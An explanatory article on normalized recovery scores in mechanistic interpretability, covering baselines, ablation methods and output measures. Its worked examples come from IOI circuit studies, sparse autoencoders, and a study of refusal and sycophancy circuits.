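# Normalized recovery scores in mechanistic interpretability: logit difference recovered and loss recovered

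## What a recovery score is and how it is computed

A normalized recovery score is a percentage that compares the performance of part of a neural network with that of the whole. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, use it when they think they have found the components behind a behaviour. They run the model with only those components working normally, measure how much of the behaviour remains, and place the result on a scale where 100% is the intact model and 0% is a model that lacks the relevant information. They use the same calculation to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a few active features at a time. In that case, the percentage measures how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the rebuilt activations replace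 the real ones.

Recent papers use the score in both ways. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines language models of up to 27 billion parameters that grade text. In 21 of its 25 model-task pairs, restoring at most 200 internal connections recovers nearly all of the signal behind the grade. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the loss version of the score to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

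### What a language model puts out

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a number, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Adding 1 to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay put. A single logit therefore has an arbitrary zero point, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remind their readers. The difference between two logits has no such problem, because it equals the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens:

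$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ averaged over a body of text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.71 if the model gave it a probability of 0.49, and 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1.

Much of the work on recovery scores goes back to one task, indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of them, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and studied how the 2019 language model GPT-2 small completes them. Their main output measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus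 the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the repeated one.

GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the prompts, but the correct name's average probability was only 49%, since much of the probability goes to words that are neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI, which is presumably lower than 99.3% because a correct answer there has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. Logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, which is the part of the task that Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

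### Circuits, patching and ablation

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final sum.

A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. The IOI circuit consists of 26 attention heads at particular token positions, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use this at the end of the prompt to steer attention away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

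To test such a claim, researchers switch off everything else. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating all the connections outside it doesn't change the model's behaviour on the task. In practice the behaviour nearly always changes somewhat, so researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and usually express it as a recovery score.

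Switching a component off is less simple than it sounds, because later components expect some input from it and something has to go in its place. One source of replacement values is another run of the same model. Activation patching, the technique of copying activations between runs, takes three runs in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe:

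- The clean run uses the original prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", and stores the internal activations.
- The corrupted run uses a prompt with the key information changed. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John".
- The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but one component gets the activation it had in the clean run.

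If the logit difference moves back towards Mary in the patched run, the component carries information about which name to output. The two prompts are alike in almost every other way. Both are in English, describe a gift, and stop where a name belongs, so patching between them cannot identify the components that handle those shared features.

One can also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Suppose component C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring back the behaviour, since B is still wrong, so this experiment would miss A. Corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour, which shows that A matters.

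Ablation means replacing an activation in order to remove its information. Three replacement values are common.

**Zero ablation** replaces the activation with zeros. It is the easiest method to implement, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset.

**Mean ablation** replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each template, over prompts with three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi ..."). This keeps information about grammar but removes the fact that one name occurs twice, which they did deliberately because the circuit is supposed to detect that repetition.

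**Resample ablation** puts in the value from a single other prompt, usually the corrupted one. It is activation patching under another name.

The usual way to test a whole circuit is to run the clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit. Another is to run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, as *Judge Circuits* does. Both test whether the output resembles the full model's. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that restoring whole components in a corrupted run can let clean information flow through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting each of those connections individually prevents this. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure.

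### The formula

With everything outside the circuit ablated, the IOI circuit reaches an average logit difference of about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. Whether that shortfall is large depends on the full model's logit difference, which varies with the prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time ("Mary had a good day"), the full model's logit difference dropped to 1.23. A shortfall of 0.46 is 13% of 3.56 but would be 37% of 1.23.

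Other raw measures are just as hard to compare across settings. A model's loss depends on how predictable the text is. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* notes that the squared error of a reconstructed activation varies a lot across layers and model sizes, as later layers tend to have larger activations. Researchers normalize so that they can compare results from different prompts, tasks and models.

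The general formula is

$$R = \frac{m_\text{circuit} - m_\text{baseline}}{m_\text{full} - m_\text{baseline}}$$

where $m$ is the output measure, for instance the average logit difference. The full-model value $m_\text{full}$ comes from the intact model on the clean prompts and counts as 100%. The baseline value $m_\text{baseline}$ counts as 0% and usually comes from the corrupted run or from a model with everything ablated. The denominator is the gap between the two, and $R$ is the share of the gap that the circuit covers. For IOI with a baseline of zero,

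$$R = \frac{3.10 - 0}{3.56 - 0} = 0.87$$

This is the 87% that Wang and colleagues report. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which gives the same result as the formula with a baseline if the baseline is zero. Zero is a reasonable baseline for their set-up. Once every attention head outputs its average over prompts with other names, no information about John or Mary can reach the last position. The two names are equally likely to be the right answer, so the fully ablated model's logit difference should average zero.

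The score does not depend on the units of the output measure. Replace $m$ by $a\,m + b$, with any constants $a \neq 0$ and $b$, and the constants drop out:

$$\frac{(a\,m_\text{circuit} + b) - (a\,m_\text{baseline} + b)}{(a\,m_\text{full} + b) - (a\,m_\text{baseline} + b)} = \frac{a\,(m_\text{circuit} - m_\text{baseline})}{a\,(m_\text{full} - m_\text{baseline})} = R$$

So the recovery score is the same whether one measures loss in natural or binary logarithms. It also doesn't matter that a good model has a high logit difference but a low loss, since flipping the metric's sign corresponds to $a = -1$.

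Rescaling both metrics leaves the plain ratio $m_\text{circuit}/m_\text{full}$ unchanged, but adding a constant to both does not. For example, adding 1 to both logit differences changes 3.10/3.56 (87%) to 4.10/4.56 (90%). This rarely causes trouble with logit differences, because zero has a natural meaning (even odds between the two answers) and there is no reason to shift it. Cross-entropy loss has no comparable zero point for a model that has lost its information, so a score based on loss needs an explicit baseline.

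Nonlinear transformations do change $R$. Take the IOI values again, treat them for simplicity as if they came from a single prompt, and convert each logit difference $d$ into the probability of Mary when only Mary and John are allowed, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The full model's 3.56 becomes 0.972, the circuit's 3.10 becomes 0.957 and the baseline's 0 becomes 0.5. Then

$$R = \frac{0.957 - 0.5}{0.972 - 0.5} = 0.97$$

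The same circuit, with the same logits, scores 87% when recovery is computed from the logit difference and 97% when it is computed from probabilities. Probabilities change little near 1, so a loss of 0.46 in the logit difference barely lowers them. Two papers that report "recovery" with different output measures are therefore reporting different quantities, even if everything else matches.

### Versions in use

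Papers use several related formulas, often under the same name. In the table, $d$ is the logit difference and $H$ is the cross-entropy loss.

| Version | Formula | 0% means | 100% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio ("logit difference recovered") | $d_\text{circuit} / d_\text{full}$ | both answers equally likely | same logit difference as the full model |
| Explicit baseline | $(m_\text{circuit} - m_\text{baseline}) / (m_\text{full} - m_\text{baseline})$ | no better than the ablated model or corrupted run | same value as the full model |
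| Single-component patching effect | $(d_\text{patched} - d_\text{corrupted}) / (d_\text{clean} - d_\text{corrupted})$ | the patch restores nothing | the patch restores the clean value |
| Fractional logit difference decrease | $1 - d_\text{patched} / d_\text{clean}$ | the patch changes nothing | the patch wipes out the logit difference |
| Loss recovered | $(H_\text{zero} - H_\text{SAE}) / (H_\text{zero} - H_\text{original})$ | as bad as setting the activations to zero | as good as the original activations |

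Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use the version with an explicit baseline in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they looked for circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. One of their tasks tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, such as whether it favours "are" over "is" after "The parents". Their baseline is the output measure with the whole model mean-ablated. They describe it as the model's "prior" performance, the level it reaches when it has information about the task in general but none about the particular input. An 86-node circuit that they annotated by hand, for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, scored only 0.21 on this scale.

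How far the plain ratio and the explicit baseline can drift apart is visible in *A Implies B* (2024), which traces how language models solve small logic puzzles ("A or B implies C. A is true. B is false. What is the truth value of C?"). The test replaces all attention heads outside the circuit with their values on a prompt that has a different answer. For the model Gemma-2-9B, a circuit of 13 heads reaches 0.94 of the full logit difference. But the empty circuit scores −1.0, because a model in which every head holds the values for the other prompt gives the other prompt's answer with full confidence. On this scale a useless circuit sits at −100%. Putting the empty circuit at zero gives

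$$R = \frac{0.94 - (-1.0)}{1 - (-1.0)} = 0.97$$

The two versions nearly agree at the top of the scale but differ in the middle. When the researchers removed the family of heads that process the facts in the puzzle from the circuit, the plain ratio fell to 0.17. The paper counts this among the removals that leave the effect "almost trivial". With the baseline subtracted, the same result is 0.59, which means the circuit still recovers more than half of the gap.

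The single-component patching effect is algebraically the same as the explicit-baseline formula, but it comes from a different experiment. Zhang and Nanda restore one attention head in an otherwise corrupted run, then repeat this for every head to see which ones matter. The result measures how much a head can restore by itself. The effects of single heads need not add up to the score of the circuit they form, as in the case where C depends on both A and B. *A Implies B* uses this kind of score for single heads and the plain ratio for the whole circuit, so a head's 0.5 and a circuit's 0.5 in that paper are on different scales.

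The fractional logit difference decrease is one minus the plain ratio. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use it for patches that are meant to make GPT-2 small answer "John" instead of "Mary", so a high score means that the patch succeeded in disrupting the task. Patching the whole residual stream at one point in the network scored 123.6%, which means that the logit difference became −23.6% of its original value and the wrong name had the higher logit. They patch between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names in the first clause ("John and Mary" against "Mary and John"), so the right answer is Mary in both. The two unpatched runs therefore have roughly the same logit difference, and the usual gap formula would divide by something close to zero.

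Loss recovered applies the explicit-baseline formula to sparse autoencoders. One runs the language model on ordinary text three times: with its original activations at some layer, with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place. Papers write the result in different ways. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has

$$1 - \frac{H_\text{SAE} - H_\text{original}}{H_\text{zero} - H_\text{original}}$$

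while *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has $(H_\text{SAE} - H_\text{zero})/(H_\text{original} - H_\text{zero})$. These are the same number. With invented losses of 3.0 for the original activations, 3.2 for the reconstruction and 8.0 for zeros, the first expression gives $1 - 0.2/5.0$ and the second gives $(-4.8)/(-5.0)$, and both equal 96%. The example also hints at why such scores tend to be high. Setting the activations to zero does so much harm to the loss that, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns, even a poor reconstruction can score well.

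## Choosing the baseline

The effect of a bad baseline is easiest to see after subtracting the score from 1:

$$1 - R = \frac{m_\text{full} - m_\text{circuit}}{m_\text{full} - m_\text{baseline}}$$

The numerator is the circuit's shortfall, which does not depend on the baseline. A worse baseline widens the gap in the denominator, so the same shortfall is a smaller fraction of it.

Take a full model with a logit difference of 3.5 and a circuit that reaches 3.0:

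| Baseline value | Gap | Shortfall of 0.5 as a share of the gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 | 3.5 | 14% | 86% |
| −3.5 | 7.0 | 7% | 93% |

A baseline of 2.0 could come from a mild corruption that leaves much of the information the model uses intact. A baseline of 0 means the model gives the two names equal probability. The baseline of −3.5 comes from a prompt with the names swapped, where the model favors the other name by an equal margin.

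To convert a score from one baseline to another, one needs only the two gaps:

$$R_\text{new} = 1 - (1 - R_\text{old}) \cdot \frac{\text{gap}_\text{old}}{\text{gap}_\text{new}}$$

For instance, the IOI circuit's score rises from 87% to about 94% if its logit difference stays at 3.10 and the baseline is set to −3.56. A low baseline also shrinks the differences between circuits' scores. In the example above, a second circuit that reaches only 2.5 would score 33%, 71% or 86%, depending on the baseline. It would trail the first circuit by 33 points with the highest baseline and by 7 with the lowest.

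The choice of baseline can't change which of two circuits scores higher if they share a task, a full model and a baseline, but it can if the circuits are for different tasks. Suppose one circuit reaches a logit difference of 3.0 on a task where the full model reaches 4.0, and another reaches 1.6 on a task where the full model reaches 2.0. With a baseline of 0 for both, they score 75% and 80%. If the baselines are instead the logit differences of the corrupted runs, say −4.0 and 1.0, the scores are 88% and 60%.

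### The ablation changes the circuit's output too

The calculations so far hold the circuit's own value fixed. In practice, researchers who pick a different baseline have usually picked a different ablation, and that also changes what the circuit puts out. With $a$ for the ablation method and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit (everything ablated), the score is

$$R(a) = \frac{m(C, a) - m(\varnothing, a)}{m_\text{full} - m(\varnothing, a)}$$

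Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this version in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The ablation affects three terms in the formula, and its effects can offset each other. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5. With mean ablation, a circuit reaches 3.0 and the empty circuit is at 0. With activations from swapped-name prompts, the circuit reaches only 2.2 and the empty circuit is at −3.5. The circuit has lost more than a quarter of its logit difference, but its score drops only from 86% to 81% because the gap between the full model and the empty circuit is wider. The plain ratio would have dropped from 86% to 63%.

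In the IOI task, it is fairly easy to separate the baseline's effect on the circuit's output from its effect on the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one. When every attention head is ablated, the logit difference averages 0 as long as the replacement values are unrelated to the prompt's names. Such values include zeros, means over prompts with unrelated names, activations from a single such prompt, and trained constants. Switching among these four doesn't change the gap, so any change in the score comes from a change in the circuit's output.

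### What each replacement counts as nothing

| Replacement | What the ablated model still has | Average logit difference with everything ablated (IOI) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | no input from the ablated components, not even their usual offset | 0 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | what those prompts have in common, such as grammar | 0 |
| One prompt with unrelated names | normal activations for other names | 0 |
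| One prompt with the names swapped | normal activations for the opposite answer | about −3.5 |
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings | whatever survives the noise | 0 or somewhat higher, depending on the noise |
| Learned constants | the fixed values that do the least harm | 0 |

Zero ablation is the hardest test because it removes even the constant offset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which cuts models down to the components a task needs, tried both zero and mean ablation. The cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation to check whether the findings hold.

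With mean ablation, the result depends on the prompts used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily with the number of prompts averaged. This is presumably because a mean over a few prompts still retains some information about the names in them.

With resample ablation, the result depends on how the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one. For "John and Mary ... John", Heimersheim and Nanda list several options. "Alice and Bob ... Alice" keeps the structure and changes the names, so it shows where the model represents the identity of the names. "John and Mary ... Mary" changes which name is the indirect object. "Alice and Bob ... Charlie" changes every name and removes the repetition, which makes it suitable for checking a complete circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt can also change the task itself. If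 it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

Under resample ablation, the circuit can still use any information that the original and replacement prompts share, even if it doesn't compute that information itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats performance under resample ablation as an upper bound on what a circuit can do by itself.

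Gaussian noise provides a baseline without a second prompt. One adds random numbers to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of important words, such as the subject of a factual statement. The baseline depends on the amount of noise, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less than the customary amount, the model can still recover the right answer. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% without noise and still 12.3% with the customary amount of noise on the subject. Replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant lowered it to 8.7%.

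Li and Janson proposed learned constants because they think other ablations do two things at once. One is deletion, the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. The other they call spoofing: the replacement value feeds later components information about some other prompt, or a combination they never met in training, and that does damage of its own. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they set component $A$ to the constant that brings the ablated model as close as possible to the full one:

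$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X \, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction with $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between the two. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant $a$, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over its possible values, and an average is never below the minimum.

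For the median attention head or MLP of GPT-2 small on IOI, the learned constant causes 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage caused by mean ablation, and 17.7% of the damage caused by resampling from a random other IOI prompt. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under learned constants has a 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation and an 88% lower loss than the best under resampling.

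These are raw losses, and the recovery score may not rise as much, because learned constants also lower the loss of the empty circuit and so narrow the gap between it and the full model. The constants must also be retrained for each circuit, so a low loss is a result for the circuit and its constants together, and the circuit may not achieve it without them.

### Restoring or destroying, nodes or edges

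Two experiments with the same clean and corrupted prompts, and therefore the same baseline, can still give different scores if they patch in different directions. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

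Restoring the neuron's clean activation in a corrupted run with random words makes the model predict "Prize" again, for a score of 100%, although this "circuit" lacks the head. The neuron's stored activation already contains the head's contribution because it comes from a run in which the head worked. Starting from the clean run and corrupting everything except the neuron removes that contribution, and the model no longer predicts "Prize". Restoring activations can therefore give a score of 100% to a mere cross-section of the circuit, whereas the behaviour survives corruption of everything else only if the whole path from input to output is kept.

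Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but destroying one changes nothing because the other still works. GPT-2 small has this redundancy on IOI. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, other heads took over the copying, and the logit difference of their circuit fell by only 5%.

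Researchers also have to choose whether to ablate whole components (nodes) or single connections between them (edges). Edge ablation is a stricter test of claims about connections, because node ablation leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those the researchers never claimed were part of the circuit.

### How far the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit in terms of connections but got their 87% by ablating nodes, with means and at specified token positions. Miller and colleagues reran the test with other settings:

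- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Resampling from prompts with unrelated names gave lower scores than taking means over such prompts. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at all token positions, instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies, consistently gave lower scores.

They scored with the plain ratio, so the denominator was always the full model's logit difference. The changes come entirely from the circuit's output.

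The edge-level test with specified positions matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most closely, and its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying and suspect that the original researchers would have included different connections if they had seen such scores. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) accounts for the score's dependence on the test method by evaluating a circuit together with a "patching setting", which specifies what to replace outside the circuit and where the replacement values come from.

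Miller and colleagues argue that these are more than measurement problems, because which circuit is correct depends on how one tests for it. Their example is a model built with Tracr, which compiles a small program into transformer weights without training, so the model's algorithm is known exactly. The model reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has two layers, and only the first MLP and the second attention head contribute to the computation.

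The head gets one of its inputs directly from the embeddings and uses only the position of each token from that input. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling this connection from another string leaves the output unchanged, which implies that the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the connection with zeros removes the positional information and makes the model fail, which implies that it is part of the circuit.

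The choice of baseline affected a comparison of algorithms that find circuits automatically. Conmy and colleagues tested three such algorithms, all based on resampling, against a "true" circuit based on zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues replaced this with the true circuit under resampling and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

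Some findings are less sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backup heads that take over from the name movers, and scores a ranking of heads by how well it separates the backups from other heads (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scores between 0.603 (zero ablation) and 0.753 (mean ablation). The paper's own method, which accounts for self-repair by the backups, scores between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements tested.

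### Noise against token replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting a prompt with Gaussian noise to replacing its key words with similar ones ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"). To study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with token replacement. Earlier work had interpreted this peak as the site where the model retrieves the fact. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise.

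On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found a more concentrated effect with token replacement than with noise, so they do not conclude that noise always exaggerates. But their IOI experiments suggest that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads put 58% of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps this pattern but exchanges the names, so the heads work normally and give the other answer. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention, with 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other. Noise also made an early head that helps with the task appear to hurt it.

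Next they restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered 104% of the gap after token replacement but only 49% after noise. Part of the difference might come from the size of the gap. Noise presumably leaves the model near even odds between the two names, which makes the gap about half as wide as with swapped names. On the wider gap, the missing 51% would be about 26%, and the score would be 74%. That is still well below 104%, so the noise must also have damaged something that restoring these heads does not repair. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupted information reaches the name movers by other routes.

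Even with token replacement, the results depend on which token one replaces. Changing the second "John" and patching heads one at a time identifies only one of the three name movers, whereas changing the two names in the first clause identifies all three with almost every technique.

### Refusal and sycophancy: the endpoints define the circuit

The same issue arises in newer work on safety-relevant behaviours. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) studied how the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses harmful requests and how it flatters users. They started from directions in the model's activations that earlier research had found to control each trait. They then looked for the connections that produce the model's value along each direction, and scored them with the explicit-baseline formula.

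For refusal, the clean endpoint is the model's normal run on a harmful prompt, and the corrupted endpoint is a run with the refusal direction removed. On 64 harmful prompts, the model's average log-odds of refusing are 4.943. Removing the direction at layer 15 only lowers them to −4.064, and removing it at every layer lowers them to −12.642. The gap between the endpoints is therefore 9.0 for single-layer removal and 17.6 for removal at every layer.

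One of their experiments shows how the baseline affects the score. Ablating a set of 3,000 connections brought the log-odds down to −9.734. Restoring a single number per token, the layer-15 value along the refusal direction, raised them to 4.099. With −9.734 as the baseline, the restoration recovers 94.2% of the drop. The same shortfall of 0.844 would give 90.6% with a baseline of −4.064 and 95.2% with a baseline of −12.642.

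Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report that 699 of 260,956 connections recover 98.84% of the value along the refusal direction at layer 15, after they remove that direction at every layer. As they acknowledge, the score does not show how the model gets from a harmful prompt to that value. They call the result a "reconstruction circuit" because it depends on the endpoints.

The sycophancy experiments compared a narrow endpoint with a natural one. The narrow version changed only the value along the sycophancy direction, replacing it with the value from a run with instructions not to flatter. A connected circuit of 14,656 connections then recovered 77.1% of the value in the model's responses, and 16,451 connections recovered 101.3% of the value in the prompt. The natural version changed the instructions themselves. Recovering 82.89% of a value along the direction then took 200,000 connections.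 A circuit of 9,776 connections running from the instructions to the output recovered only 16.9% of the difference in the model's preference between a flattering and a normal answer.

This is probably because different instructions change much more than one direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed 29.73% of the preference for flattering answers by replacing only the value along the sycophancy direction at layer 20, and 80.80% by replacing the entire state at that layer. When a corrupted run differs from the clean run in only one respect, a small circuit can explain the difference.

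### Is there a right baseline?

Miller and colleagues think the right baseline depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. In their view, researchers should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the components that determine that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that for granted and only want to explain how the model picks the name. Mueller and colleagues hold a similar view of corrupted prompts, and their benchmark fixes these prompts in advance so that all methods face the same task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, which shows how much of the effect depends on the intervention.

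Results may not always depend much on the choice of baseline. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how protein language models detect repeated sequences. It used four ways of corrupting the input and tested circuits found with one corruption on the others. The choice of corruption affected the size of the circuits more than the mechanism they pointed to.

Others argue that some baselines are better because they keep the network's activations within their normal range. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement for this reason. *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal by Chan and colleagues for testing explanations of networks, made the argument earlier, against both zeros and means. The average of normal activations may not be a normal activation, and training does not determine how the network reacts to it. The proposal also describes a network in which a backup module takes over whenever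 the main module outputs zero. Replacing the main module's output with zeros triggers the backup, so performance holds up and the main module looks irrelevant. An activation from another prompt would not trigger the backup, and performance would drop.

Li and Janson's results suggest that resampling isn't necessarily a safe choice. An activation from another prompt is normal by itself but can conflict with the model's other activations. In their IOI experiments, replacing activations with those from a random other prompt did far more damage than replacing them with a learned constant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on practical grounds. It accepts that this is a weaker test than causal scrubbing but considers the weakness acceptable, and it reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching does.

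Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching with natural values can also produce unnatural activations. Suppose that a network's activations have two coordinates and always lie within a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, even though both original points are possible. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured such departures in real models under three common methods, including sparse-autoencoder reconstruction. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the experiment can then seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Circuit tests always mix activations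 in this way, because they keep clean activations inside the circuit and replace those outside it.

The argument for keeping activations normal is a good reason to avoid Gaussian noise when a suitable second prompt exists, and a weaker reason to avoid zeros and means. But it doesn't determine the baseline, because a prompt with unrelated names and a prompt with swapped names are equally ordinary text. The baseline is 0 with unrelated names and about −3.5 with swapped names, so a circuit whose logit difference is 0.5 below the full model's scores 86% with the first and 93% with the second.

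## Choosing the output measure: logit difference, probability or KL divergence

The same patched logits can give different recovery scores, depending on the output measure. For example, a model that can give only two answers might have a logit difference in favour of the correct answer of +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. The table gives the recovery scores of five patches, each producing a different logit difference.

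| Patched logit difference | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability of the correct answer | Recovery in KL divergence from the clean output | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −25% | −1.6% | −51% | wrong |
| −2 | 25% | 10.5% | 48% | wrong |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 84% | tie |
| +2 | 75% | 90% | 98% | correct |
| +6 | 125% | 102% | 99.5% | correct |

The logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a gap of 8, so a patched value $d$ scores $(d+4)/8$. The probability, $q = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, is 0.982 in the clean run and 0.018 in the corrupted run, a gap of 0.964. A patched logit difference of −2 gives a probability of 0.119 and a probability score of (0.119 − 0.018)/0.964, or 10.5%.

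KL divergence measures how far the patched distribution is from the clean one. With $p = 0.982$ for the clean probability of the correct answer,

$$D(d) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The clean run has a divergence of 0 from itself and the corrupted run has a divergence of 3.856, so the score is $1 - D(d)/3.856$. At $d = -2$ the divergence is 2.001, so the score is 48%.

The probability column follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, so probability changes fast when the two answers are about equally likely and slowly when one is nearly certain. Raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 adds 0.10 to the probability, while raising it from −2 to 0 adds 0.38. Between the corrupted value of −4 and the clean value of +4, probability recovery is therefore lower than logit difference recovery when the patched logit difference is negative and higher when it is positive. Probability recovery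 also saturates at both ends. The clean model's probability is only 0.018 below 1, so no patch can score above 101.9%, and the corrupted model's is only 0.018 above 0, so no patch can score below −1.9%.

KL recovery cannot exceed 100%, because the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. A patch that overshoots the clean value loses points just as one that falls short does. The score is also very flat near the top. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) derives an approximation for small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits, which at the usual softmax temperature of 1 is

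$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{Var}_{i \sim p}(\Delta z_i)$$

The variance here weights each token by its clean probability. It depends on the square of the logit error, so halving a small error cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. In the two-answer model, a patch that reaches +3 is still a quarter short of the clean logit difference, but its recovery score is 87.5% using logit difference, 97% using probability and 99.7% using KL divergence.

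These shapes also depend on the baseline. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0 instead of −4, the scores cover only the upper half of the sigmoid, and a patched value of +2 scores 50% in logit difference, 79% in probability and 88% in KL. With such a baseline, both probability and KL give any partial recovery a higher score than logit difference does. This is why the IOI circuit's 87% became 97% when converted to probabilities.

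### The case for logit difference

Normalized logit difference is the usual choice in patching experiments, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls it standard. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several measures, but they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

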